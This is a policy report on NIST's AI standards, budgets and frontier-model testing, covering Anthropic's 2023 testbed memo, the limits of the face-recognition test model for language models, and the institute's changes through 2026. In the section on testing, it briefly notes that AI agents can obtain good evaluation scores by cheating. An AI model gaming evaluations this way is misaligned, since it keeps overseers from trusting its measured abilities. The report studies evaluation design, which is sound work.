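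A draft of Lieu's narrower bill from March, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), would have NIST write new standards consistent with the framework, including minimum requirements, for AI that agencies or their contractors use. National security systems would be exempt. Once a standard was ready for wide use, NIST would send it to the Secretary of Commerce, who would issue it under the law that already makes NIST's security standards compulsory for agencies.

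The draft would also fill some of the gaps in Measure. NIST would have to identify or develop performance measures for agencies' AI, and its standards would have to allow "conformity assessment", or checks on whether a system meets them. These duties would apply to whatever version of the framework was current, so the standards would reflect the revision.

The draft gives much less detail on how to develop the tests. NIST would first review existing voluntary standards for testing the AI that agencies buy, then bring together interested parties and write standards of its own. But the review is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would not have to start it until Congress provided the money.

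## How much money and staff did NIST get for AI?

In the 2020 Act, Congress made much of NIST's AI work optional. It authorized $211.8 million for fiscal years 2021 to 2023, but NIST received roughly $99 million, less than half. A fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal year 2023 had already started when ChatGPT came out.

### Five years of figures

NIST pays for its AI work from its laboratory account, which has no separate budget line for AI. Congress usually sets a minimum for AI spending in a statement that accompanies the appropriations act. NIST may spend more, but it has to take the difference from other laboratory work.

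The authorized sums in the table come from the U.S. Code. The requested sums include both existing and new AI work. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Requested | Received | Received as share of authorized | AI positions: existing, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.0 | (before the Act) | about 30 | 48% | – |
| 2022 | 70.4 | 45.4 | at least 31 | 44% | 22, 38 |
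| 2023 | 77.4 | 45.4 | at least 38 | 49% | 22, 38 |
| 2024 | 85.2 | about 40 | no AI total | – | combined with other fields |
| 2025 | 93.7 | 82.7 | no AI total | – | 28, 72 |

The 2021 figure is an estimate. Congress told NIST to spend at least $6.5 million more on AI than in 2020, but *Final FY21 Appropriations* (Schwarber, 2021) points out that NIST had not reported its 2020 spending. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2022 Budget Submission to Congress* (2021) lists the existing AI programme at $30.42 million, which would put 2020 spending at about $24 million.

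For 2022, NIST asked for an additional $15 million for AI. Congress told it to spend at least $31 million, roughly what it was already spending, according to Ambrose's *NIST Budget* (2022). NIST requested the same increase again in its *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Submission to Congress* (2022). This time Congress approved part of it, an increase of at least $4 million on a budget of about $34 million, according to the American Institute of Physics's *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023).

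The 2023 figure of $38 million is uncertain. A year later, when NIST was still planning from 2023 funding levels, it listed its existing AI programme at $35 million. NIST and Congress may have counted different projects as AI. By the lower figure, NIST received 45 percent of the authorized amount.

NIST's 2024 request for AI is hard to isolate because its *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* (2023) groups AI with quantum engineering, biotechnology and advanced communications. Together the four areas had 261 positions and $137.9 million. NIST asked for $20 million more, including $5 million for AI, which would bring the $35 million programme to about $40 million, or 47 percent of the authorized sum.

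By then outsiders, including the AI company Anthropic, were asking Congress for more. A House version of the 2024 bill included $15 million for AI standards and the risk framework, while the Senate version only told NIST to continue the work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY24 Appropriations Bills*. The final act included up to $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute, FedScoop reported, whereas the amounts in earlier years were minimums.

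The 2025 request for NIST's AI work was $82.7 million, which NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) breaks down as the existing $35 million plus an increase of $47.7 million. The total was $11 million less than the authorized $93.7 million, and this was the first time since the Act that an administration had asked for anything close to the authorized amount. People often mistake the increase for the whole request, which makes the gap look like $46 million. *Policy Recommendations*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigned for the money, describes a request "of $47.7 million for its work on AI".

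### What the positions were for

The 2025 submission listed 28 AI positions, 1 percent of the 2,808 in NIST's research account. NIST's AI work probably involved more people, because the programme had $1.25 million per position, far more than a salary. The remaining money could pay for grants, contracts and equipment, and some staff listed under other headings presumably worked on AI too.

Of the $15 million in new money in NIST's 2022 request, half would have gone to grants and about $1.8 million to staff pay and benefits. NIST wanted to create an AI Collaborative Institute, a partnership with universities and companies, because it said it "must look externally to increase capabilities and capacity".

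Even if Congress had granted the whole request, the group that tests AI systems would have grown by only about five people. Ten of the 16 new employees would have been specialists in using AI for manufacturing, materials, communications and infrastructure. The other six would have been three computer scientists, a statistician, an applied mathematician and an administrator.

NIST changed its priorities in its 2025 budget request, which it wrote after President Biden's executive order on AI. It asked for 44 new positions, including at least 14 computer scientists. The money would fund the AI Safety Institute, better evaluations of safety and trustworthiness, and early work on the testing infrastructure that advanced models would need.

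The requests also include forecasts of what the money would buy. In the 2024 submission, NIST expected to evaluate one benchmark on new AI testbeds in 2024 and ten in 2028 if it got the increase, and none in any year if it didn't. The 2025 submission has slightly higher numbers with the increase, starting at three benchmarks, and again zero without it. NIST had a reason to forecast zero because it was asking for money, but the zeros are consistent with the rest of the record. It had been asking for money to build testbeds for regular evaluation of AI since the 2023 request, and was still asking in March 2024.

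### Who left the gap

NIST received less money for AI than Congress had authorized, mostly because the White House requested less. For 2022 and 2023 together, Congress authorized $147.8 million, the administration requested $90.8 million, and NIST received at least $69 million. That left a gap of up to $78.8 million. The administration never requested $57 million of it, or at least 72 percent, and Congress turned down the rest, up to $21.8 million.

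AI was one of many priorities in those requests. For 2023 NIST sought $142.8 million in increases for its research account, spread over 13 initiatives. The $15 million for AI was less than the increases for climate and energy ($20 million) or cybersecurity ($18 million), and the same as the increase for quantum science. NIST wanted far more, about $204 million, for two programmes that help manufacturers. AI's share of the new research money fell to 7 percent in the 2024 request, then rose to 77 percent in the 2025 request.

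Congress then had to fit NIST's request into a fixed total. The bill that funds NIST also covers the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The House committee's version for 2026 came to $80.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NIST's part was $1.28 billion, less than 2 percent, so an AI programme of $30 million or $40 million was a very small item in the negotiation.

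Political deals often set total spending before the committees finish dividing it. For 2022, Democrats needed Republican votes in the Senate, so they agreed to roughly equal increases for defence and everything else. The committees then had to cut back the increases they had planned for civilian agencies, according to the Computing Research Association's *FY22 Update* (2022). The administration had asked for an increase of about 40 percent for NIST, but NIST got 3 percent, excluding earmarks. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, a deal over the national debt limit, also capped annual spending for 2024 and 2025.

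### Earmarks

For 2022, Congress brought back earmarks, which are sums that members direct to particular local projects, after a decade without them. NIST's total funding rose by nearly 20 percent that year, but $163 million of it was for 27 university projects, including $60 million for research buildings at a college of medicine in Alabama. Ambrose calls most of the money tangential to NIST's mission.

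In 2023 there were 65 projects costing about $395 million, slightly more than the $390.7 million Congress had authorized for NIST's AI work over all five years.

Earmarks make NIST look richer than it is, but cancelling them would not necessarily have helped the AI programme. Lawmakers might have given the money to another agency, or to projects in their districts under another heading. In its 2025 budget submission, NIST proposed dropping the earmarks and using the savings for investments "across NIST". This was optimistic, since the members who had requested the projects would have to approve the change. The same month, Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024) reported that Congress was adding more earmarks for 2024 while NIST remained underfunded.

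### The 2024 cut

NIST's total funding fell 10 percent, from $1,627.3 million in 2023 to $1,460 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is calculated from NIST (2024) slides, which list the 2025 request as $38.5 million higher. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the cut "devastating", according to Nextgov's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024).

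NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the committee that because of its smaller budget, NIST had frozen hiring, taken fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and reduced some programmes (Taylor, 2024). NIST therefore had to set up the AI Safety Institute in a year when it had stopped most recruitment. Four senators had asked for an additional $10 million for the institute that January, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024). Congress allowed that amount, but within a smaller total budget.

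### Failing buildings

The best independent review of NIST's resources was about its buildings. Congress ordered it in the 2021 appropriation, after years of deferred repairs, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published it in early 2023. NIST's *FY24 Presidential Budget Request Overview* cites the review to support a request for $48.6 million more for repairs, nearly ten times the increase NIST requested for AI that year.

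NIST put its backlog of maintenance and modernization at $834 million in 2022, and reported faults in its computer networks, electrical systems and pipes. One leak at the Maryland campus was losing tens of thousands of gallons of water a day. NIST had estimated that it should spend $115 million to $144 million a year on major repairs. Congress gave NIST's whole construction account $80 million in 2021 and again in 2022, then $130 million in 2023.

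NIST's building repairs and its AI programme drew on the same limited budget, although broken pipes do not themselves prevent language model testing. In *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that continued underfunding would force NIST to choose between its employees' safety and its core research. He was lobbying for the 2025 request, but the size of the repair backlog supports his argument. The National Academies' assessment was about facilities, so it does not show whether 28 positions were enough for AI.

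### Were the authorized sums a measure of need?

Comparing NIST's AI funding with the authorized sums may prove little, because those sums don't seem to have been calculated from the work to be done. Each year's authorization is 10 percent more than the one before, apart from rounding, so somebody seems to have picked a starting figure of $64 million and a growth rate.

Congress also took these sums from a House bill that would have required the measurement research, so the amounts were set for a bigger job than the one NIST got.

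NIST also normally receives less than Congress authorizes. Congress once planned to double the funding of NIST's main accounts, but they grew by only 42 percent from 2006 to 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized an increase for the whole agency to $2,283 million by 2027. The administration's 2027 request is 37 percent of that.

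NIST's budget requests are a better measure of the shortfall than the authorized amounts, since NIST had to say what it would do with the money. It received about $14 million less than it requested in 2022 and $7 million less in 2023. These gaps were much smaller than the $39 million a year between authorization and funding, but they were large for a programme of about $30 million. The requests may still understate what NIST wanted, because the White House limits what an agency may ask for.

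The shortfall may also have been smaller than it looks because outside sponsors funded some of NIST's best-known AI evaluations. DARPA paid for many of the speech and language tests, and IARPA funded TrojAI. In 2021, 674 of NIST's 3,526 positions, or 19 percent, were in its Working Capital Fund, which largely pays for work that other agencies and customers order. That share covers all of NIST's work, including instrument calibration and materials testing, so it is only a rough guide to outside funding for AI.

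However, sponsors pay for the tests they want. IARPA worried about tampered models, so NIST tested tools for detecting tampering. If no agency ordered tests of what a general-purpose model could help a criminal do, NIST had to pay for them from its own laboratory account or not run them. Projects that end when the sponsor loses interest also make it harder to build up permanent staff and equipment.

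### Funding since 2025

Congress never passed a regular spending bill for 2025 and instead used a continuing resolution, which mostly extends the previous year's funding. The Senate committee had backed NIST's full request, and the House version was $83.5 million below it. NIST's research account received $117.8 million less than requested, so NIST almost certainly did not get the full $47.7 million increase it had requested for AI.

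For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST by $325 million. A House subcommittee instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. The president signed the final act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. It rejected the cut and included $1.25 billion for NIST's research account, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*.

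Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with up to $10 million to expand the work through the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. This is about 80 percent more than NIST's AI programme had in 2021, without adjusting for inflation, but well below the $82.7 million that NIST wanted for 2025. The 2020 Act authorized sums only through 2025, and Congress funded the work anyway, which is further evidence that the authorizations had little influence on what NIST received.

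For 2027 the administration has again proposed a deep cut. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would cut the combined budget of NIST and the other agencies it covers by $670 million, just under 1 percent, according to the committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. At the start of December 2026, the House and Senate had still not agreed on the year's spending and faced an 11 December deadline.

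## Who wanted NIST to test frontier models, and what did they propose?

The push for NIST to test the most capable AI models came largely from outside the agency. NIST's own early requests for AI funding covered grants, manufacturing and measurement research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2021 paper that governments should measure AI systematically. In Senate testimony in 2022, and through Anthropic in 2023, he called for NIST to take on more of the testing.

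Other groups had related aims. The Berkeley researchers who commented on the AI Risk Management Framework wanted NIST to write guidance that developers would use to test their own models. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, called in *Emerging Technology* for a designated federal AI testbed, mainly to keep agencies from building public services on insecure AI.

### Measuring AI as governments measure inflation

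Governments track inflation and road traffic continuously, but in 2021 they mostly learned about AI by occasionally convening experts. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark argued that this was too slow. Companies had spread face recognition and deepfake software widely before governments had thought about either.

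The two researchers wanted governments to measure the AI systems already on the market and to follow the progress of AI research through public information such as published papers, benchmark scores and the computing power developers used. They thought computing power was a useful early warning for language models, because models trained with more of it tended to have larger effects, good and bad.

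Whittlestone and Clark used NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition as an example of a periodic audit, and thought governments could produce such results continuously. They also pointed out that Gender Shades, the MIT study of programs that guess a person's sex, had built on an earlier NIST data set and method. Government measurement had therefore helped outside researchers find a problem in commercial products.

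They did not say that NIST should run the new scheme. In their proposal, a government could fund teams in existing agencies or create a new department, and it could hire outside researchers as long as it set the goals and kept the core data. They worried about a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials making decisions. NIST could easily become such a body, because it regulates nobody and depends on others to act on its results.

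When they made their proposal in 2021, Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' technology. An official tester would have seen only what an ordinary customer could buy, so NIST could not have examined a frontier model before its release.

### Testing before release

Clark went further when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) said that testing AI both before and after deployment would reduce its risks, and that the government could support this testing through NIST. He compared it to the product safety standards that let people trust cars, food and drugs.

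His main reason was that developers do not know everything their models can do. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, outside users discovered that it could write simple computer programs. Few outsiders could study such models closely, because training one cost millions to tens of millions of dollars and a handful of companies trained nearly all of them.

Clark asked Congress to fund the CHIPS and Science Act in full, including its testbeds. He suggested that NIST could send out teams to learn which tests people most needed and then create them, or choose specific tests to go with the risk framework it was still drafting. He did not estimate the cost. He was open about his company's interest, saying Anthropic "really can't get enough of" outside tests. He also disclosed that an Anthropic model had written nearly all of his conclusion, which recommended spending on testbeds and evaluation.

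The testimony cited NIST's face recognition test as proof that this could work. According to Clark, NIST updated the test significantly after Gender Shades to show how accuracy varied between groups. The 2019 study added a great deal, but NIST had been giving developers figures on demographic differences since 2017, a year before Gender Shades. The example therefore supports the idea that a standing test can expand when a new concern arises more than the idea that outside criticism started NIST's work on demographic differences.

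### Anthropic's memo of April 2023

By spring 2023 ChatGPT was famous, and Congress was considering the 2024 budget. Anthropic published a memo to the House and Senate subcommittees that fund NIST, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023). It recommended giving NIST's AI work $15 million more than in 2023 and about 22 more positions. NIST had already requested $5 million of that increase and, by Anthropic's estimate, about 11 of the positions.

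The company warned that its figures were approximate, because NIST's budget documents sometimes combine AI with other programmes. Even so, 22 new positions would have roughly doubled the AI staff. Anthropic thought the larger group could:

- catalogue the evaluations and benchmarks that companies and universities already used
- investigate whether those evaluations were scientifically valid, including how much technical choices affected the scores
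- design new evaluations to fix the weaknesses of the old ones
- develop technical standards for finding vulnerabilities in open-ended systems
- develop standards for what developers should disclose
- work with allied countries on international standards
- keep developing the risk framework.

Anthropic also proposed that NIST build a testbed for large language models, similar to its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST would run the testbed centrally, and participation would be voluntary. Developers would use it to catch risks before releasing a model and to compare the model with competing ones. Anthropic cited FRVT as proof that a testbed can improve safety while developers compete to build better technology.

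The proposed $15 million increase was modest for something the company called ambitious. Added to the $35 million that NIST reported for its existing AI programme, it would have brought the total to about $50 million, or 59 percent of what Congress had authorized for 2024. NIST had itself requested an extra $15 million in both 2022 and 2023. By Clark's figures from the year before, the increase might have paid for training one frontier model. The 22 people would have been spread across seven tasks, about three for each, not counting the work of building the testbed.

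Anthropic defended its proposal's small scale as an advantage. Others were calling for a new federal agency or a pause in AI development, both of which would have required long political fights. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), a post accompanying the memo, Anthropic called its idea "shovel ready". NIST already existed, had experience measuring AI and needed only money.

The memo is much less specific about the tests than about the budget. It does not name the dangers the testbed would look for, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. It gives no example of a test question or a metric, and does not specify what NIST should do if a model did badly. Whether a test like FRVT could work for language models depends on these details, though they may not belong in a funding request to Congress.

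### Would FRVT work for language models?

Parts of FRVT would transfer easily to frontier models. NIST could still be a neutral tester, give every developer the same secret questions and publish the results by name. It has since tried similar methods on language models in a 2024 pilot, which tested programs that write text and programs that try to detect AI writing. NIST published the results in June 2025. Detection suits NIST's traditional approach because the organisers can know who or what wrote each text.

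Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but most uses of a language model have no single right answer. A contract, for example, can have many good summaries. NIST had met this difficulty in its translation tests, where an automatic metric ranked readers' favorite entry sixth. A general-purpose model also has no single task to test it on.

NIST could avoid this problem by splitting the model's work into narrow tasks. The testing company Scale AI worked with NIST's AI institute to build DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). With 600 questions, the 95 percent interval around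 the best score is roughly 63 to 71 percent, so the benchmark can separate the best models from the average ones.

Defining a good score is harder. In face recognition, everybody wants fewer errors, so a vendor that improves its product also improves its rank. In dual-use chemistry, the model that scores 67 percent is the most helpful to a student and possibly to someone planning a poisoning. Competition, which Anthropic counted as a benefit of FRVT, would push developers towards higher scores. If NIST instead ranked models by how little they helped with dangerous requests, a developer could do well by making its model refuse ordinary chemistry questions. A public ranking by dangerous ability would also help criminals choose a model.

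An evaluator could score refusals as well as answers. Scale examined refusals, expecting models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions and answer low-risk, high-benefit ones, but found no such pattern. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and usually answered even when they had recognised a possible dual use.

#### From right answers to real harm

Knowing the answer to a chemistry question is also different from helping somebody make a weapon. Evaluators call the second quantity uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which one group of novices attempts a task with the model and another group attempts it without. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

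n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 1 percent of novices could complete a dangerous procedure unaided and a model raised this to 2 percent, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group, each of whom might need days in a laboratory. By contrast, NIST's computers made 195 billion face comparisons for each algorithm in the 2019 study.

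Evaluators therefore use smaller trials, easier tasks or written questions, and then have to argue that the results apply to real attacks. NIST has only recently begun to write guidance on this. It published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and will take comments until 22 February.

#### Models that change, and questions that leak

Face recognition developers send NIST a finished program, so NIST can run it again a year later and get the same result. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that AI systems "are not static products". Their examples included face recognition systems, whose owners add new photographs, so language models differ from them partly in degree. But a language model can also become more capable without being changed, when somebody connects it to new software tools or finds a better way to phrase a request. A test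 on the day of release may understate what users can do with the model six months later.

Secrecy is also a practical problem. In FRVT, developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on the photographs. A company whose most valuable possession is a frontier model may not want to hand over a copy, and would prefer NIST to send its questions to the company's own servers. The developer would then see the questions. NIST could ask the company to promise not to keep them, which depends on trust, or run the model on secure government computers, which requires expensive equipment. For its 2026 testing programme, AITE, NIST promises to protect the models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

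A tester looking for dangerous abilities wants to know the most a model can do, not how it does on average. If a model fails to break into a test network, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions. AI agents can also get a good score by cheating, a problem that NIST's AI institute has written about. Testers of face recognition algorithms don't have to worry about poor instructions or cheating.

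FRVT is therefore a good template for comparing how well language models do well-defined jobs, but a poor one for deciding whether a model is dangerous. The memo did not separate these purposes. Its less striking proposals, to catalogue existing evaluations and check their validity, did not depend on the analogy with FRVT and were probably the better place to start. After it was renamed in 2025, the institute wrote in a post on measurement science that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". Early in 2026 it was still seeking comments on basic methods for scoring models automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

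Another NIST draft, the "TEVV-Athlon" framework from the summer of 2026, takes the opposite approach to FRVT. It gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everybody, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits a technology with so many uses, but organisations with different tests can't compare their results, and FRVT was useful to buyers because it allowed comparison.

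### Objections to the plan

Companies do not usually lobby for more money for the agency that would test their products, and Clark admitted to VentureBeat that it was "a little weird". Anthropic, which had Google's backing and was trying to raise billions, stood to gain from the funding. Taxpayers would pay for tests that the company wanted anyway, and a good score from a government laboratory would help it sell its models. The company's post also listed a market for certifying AI systems among the benefits.

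Clark replied that without public money, only industry would develop the tests, because only industry was spending on them. He and Whittlestone had made the same prediction in 2021, warning that companies might end up evaluating their own systems. His reply is a good one, since Congress would control the budget and NIST would write the tests. Anthropic's interest does not make the proposal wrong. But a voluntary testbed leaves developers some power over NIST, which has nothing to test if they stay away and so has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

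Some people might also see measurement as a way to put off regulation. The memo would not have required developers to have their models tested or to delay any that failed. Anthropic said measurement was a precursor to effective regulation and "not a panacea", and that it should complement audits, companies' internal controls and laws. Face recognition can support either view. Virginia's 2022 law relies on NIST's tests and could hardly have been written without them, but it came 22 years after the first FRVT. If rules for frontier models have to wait that long for good measurements, the measurements will be of little use.

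NIST is also not known for speed. The risk framework took 18 months of drafts, and NIST tries to win broad agreement for its guidance. This objection is weaker for testing, because a tester does not need everybody's agreement. NIST chose the image sets, thresholds and metrics for FRVT itself and published results every few months. But building the tests can still be slow. Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025 and published its first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. By then, the leading companies had replaced their models several times.

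The most serious risk was to NIST's reputation for neutrality. Companies join in its work partly because it has no power to punish them, and a bad safety report on a firm's flagship model could hurt its business more than many fines. Companies also feared how others would use NIST's advice. When the US AI Safety Institute drafted guidelines on the misuse of AI models, SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, warned that lawmakers might turn the recommendations into regulation without allowing for how hard they were to carry out. SIIA had reason to expect this, because Ohio and Virginia had already given legal force to other NIST work.

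### From working group to institute

Congress did not adopt the memo's plan. The House proposed $15 million for NIST's AI work in 2024, the same amount as in the memo, perhaps by coincidence, but the final act did not include it.

In June 2023 the Commerce Department announced a volunteer NIST working group on generative AI. Its approach was closer to how NIST had written the framework than to FRVT, and it contributed to the generative AI profile that NIST published 13 months later. Also in June 2023, the House Science Committee held a hearing on AI. One member listed risks ranging from discrimination to the end of humanity, then cited the framework as notable progress under the 2020 Act, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press.

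The US AI Safety Institute followed in November 2023, under President Biden's executive order of the previous month. It took up much of what Clark had asked for in 2022, including testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 to give it access to their models. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested a model before deployment, according to NIST, and the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco.

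The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee. CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. By March 2026 its focus areas included helping American AI spread and tracking competition with China, according to slides from NIST (2026).

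In 2026 three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed agreements on testing frontier models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. So Anthropic was right that leading companies would accept a voluntary government test. They had more reason to agree than face recognition vendors did, since the alternative might have been a compulsory test.

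### Did the government stop the institute's public reports?

CAISI published some of its results, notably on Chinese models. It reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and evaluated a newer one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The main claim, as given in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), was that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. The claim was based on accounts from several unnamed people familiar with the matter.

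On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the reports. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. The letter shows that the reports worried a member of the president's own party, but it cites the newspaper and doesn't independently confirm its reporting.

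An order that President Trump signed on 2 June makes the reported instruction plausible. According to Budd's letter, the order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. If the government treats such results as secret, it would make little sense for another agency to publish similar ones.

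The institute still published some work, however. The Chinese company Z.ai released a model called GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the newspaper report, and the institute's assessment of it appears on its website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The institute has also kept publishing drafts on methods, such as the one on uplift. The restriction may have covered only American companies' models, or officials may have relaxed it after complaints like Budd's. The public record does not show which explanation is right, but it rules out a lasting ban on all reports.

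The White House was also slow to publish its own plans. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The next month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence.

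This is very different from FRVT, in which any police force could look up a vendor's error rates. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But without published results, buyers can't use the tests to choose a product, and outside scientists can't check the testers' work.

### The institute and the testbed in late 2026

The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the order replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

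CAISSI leads the government's unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, and focuses on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, as the memo's testbed would have been. It must also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards. That makes it harder for people abroad to accept it as a neutral judge of American and Chinese models, even if its measurements are sound.

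NIST has since done some work on most of the things that Anthropic asked for in 2023, though often only as a draft.

| Anthropic's request | Closest work by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Check existing evaluations | Draft practices for automated benchmarks |
| Design new evaluations | DualChem and the first three AITE tests |
| Standards for finding vulnerabilities | A taxonomy of attacks, which is not a standard |
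| Standards for disclosure | Draft templates for documenting models and data sets |
| Update the risk framework | A generative AI profile, with a revision of the framework under way |
| A voluntary testbed for language models | AITE, whose first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and video events |

AITE is the closest match to the testbed, but a different part of NIST runs it, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division. None of its first tests looks for dangerous abilities, and language-only tests are still being planned. NIST (2026) says the pace of expansion will depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.
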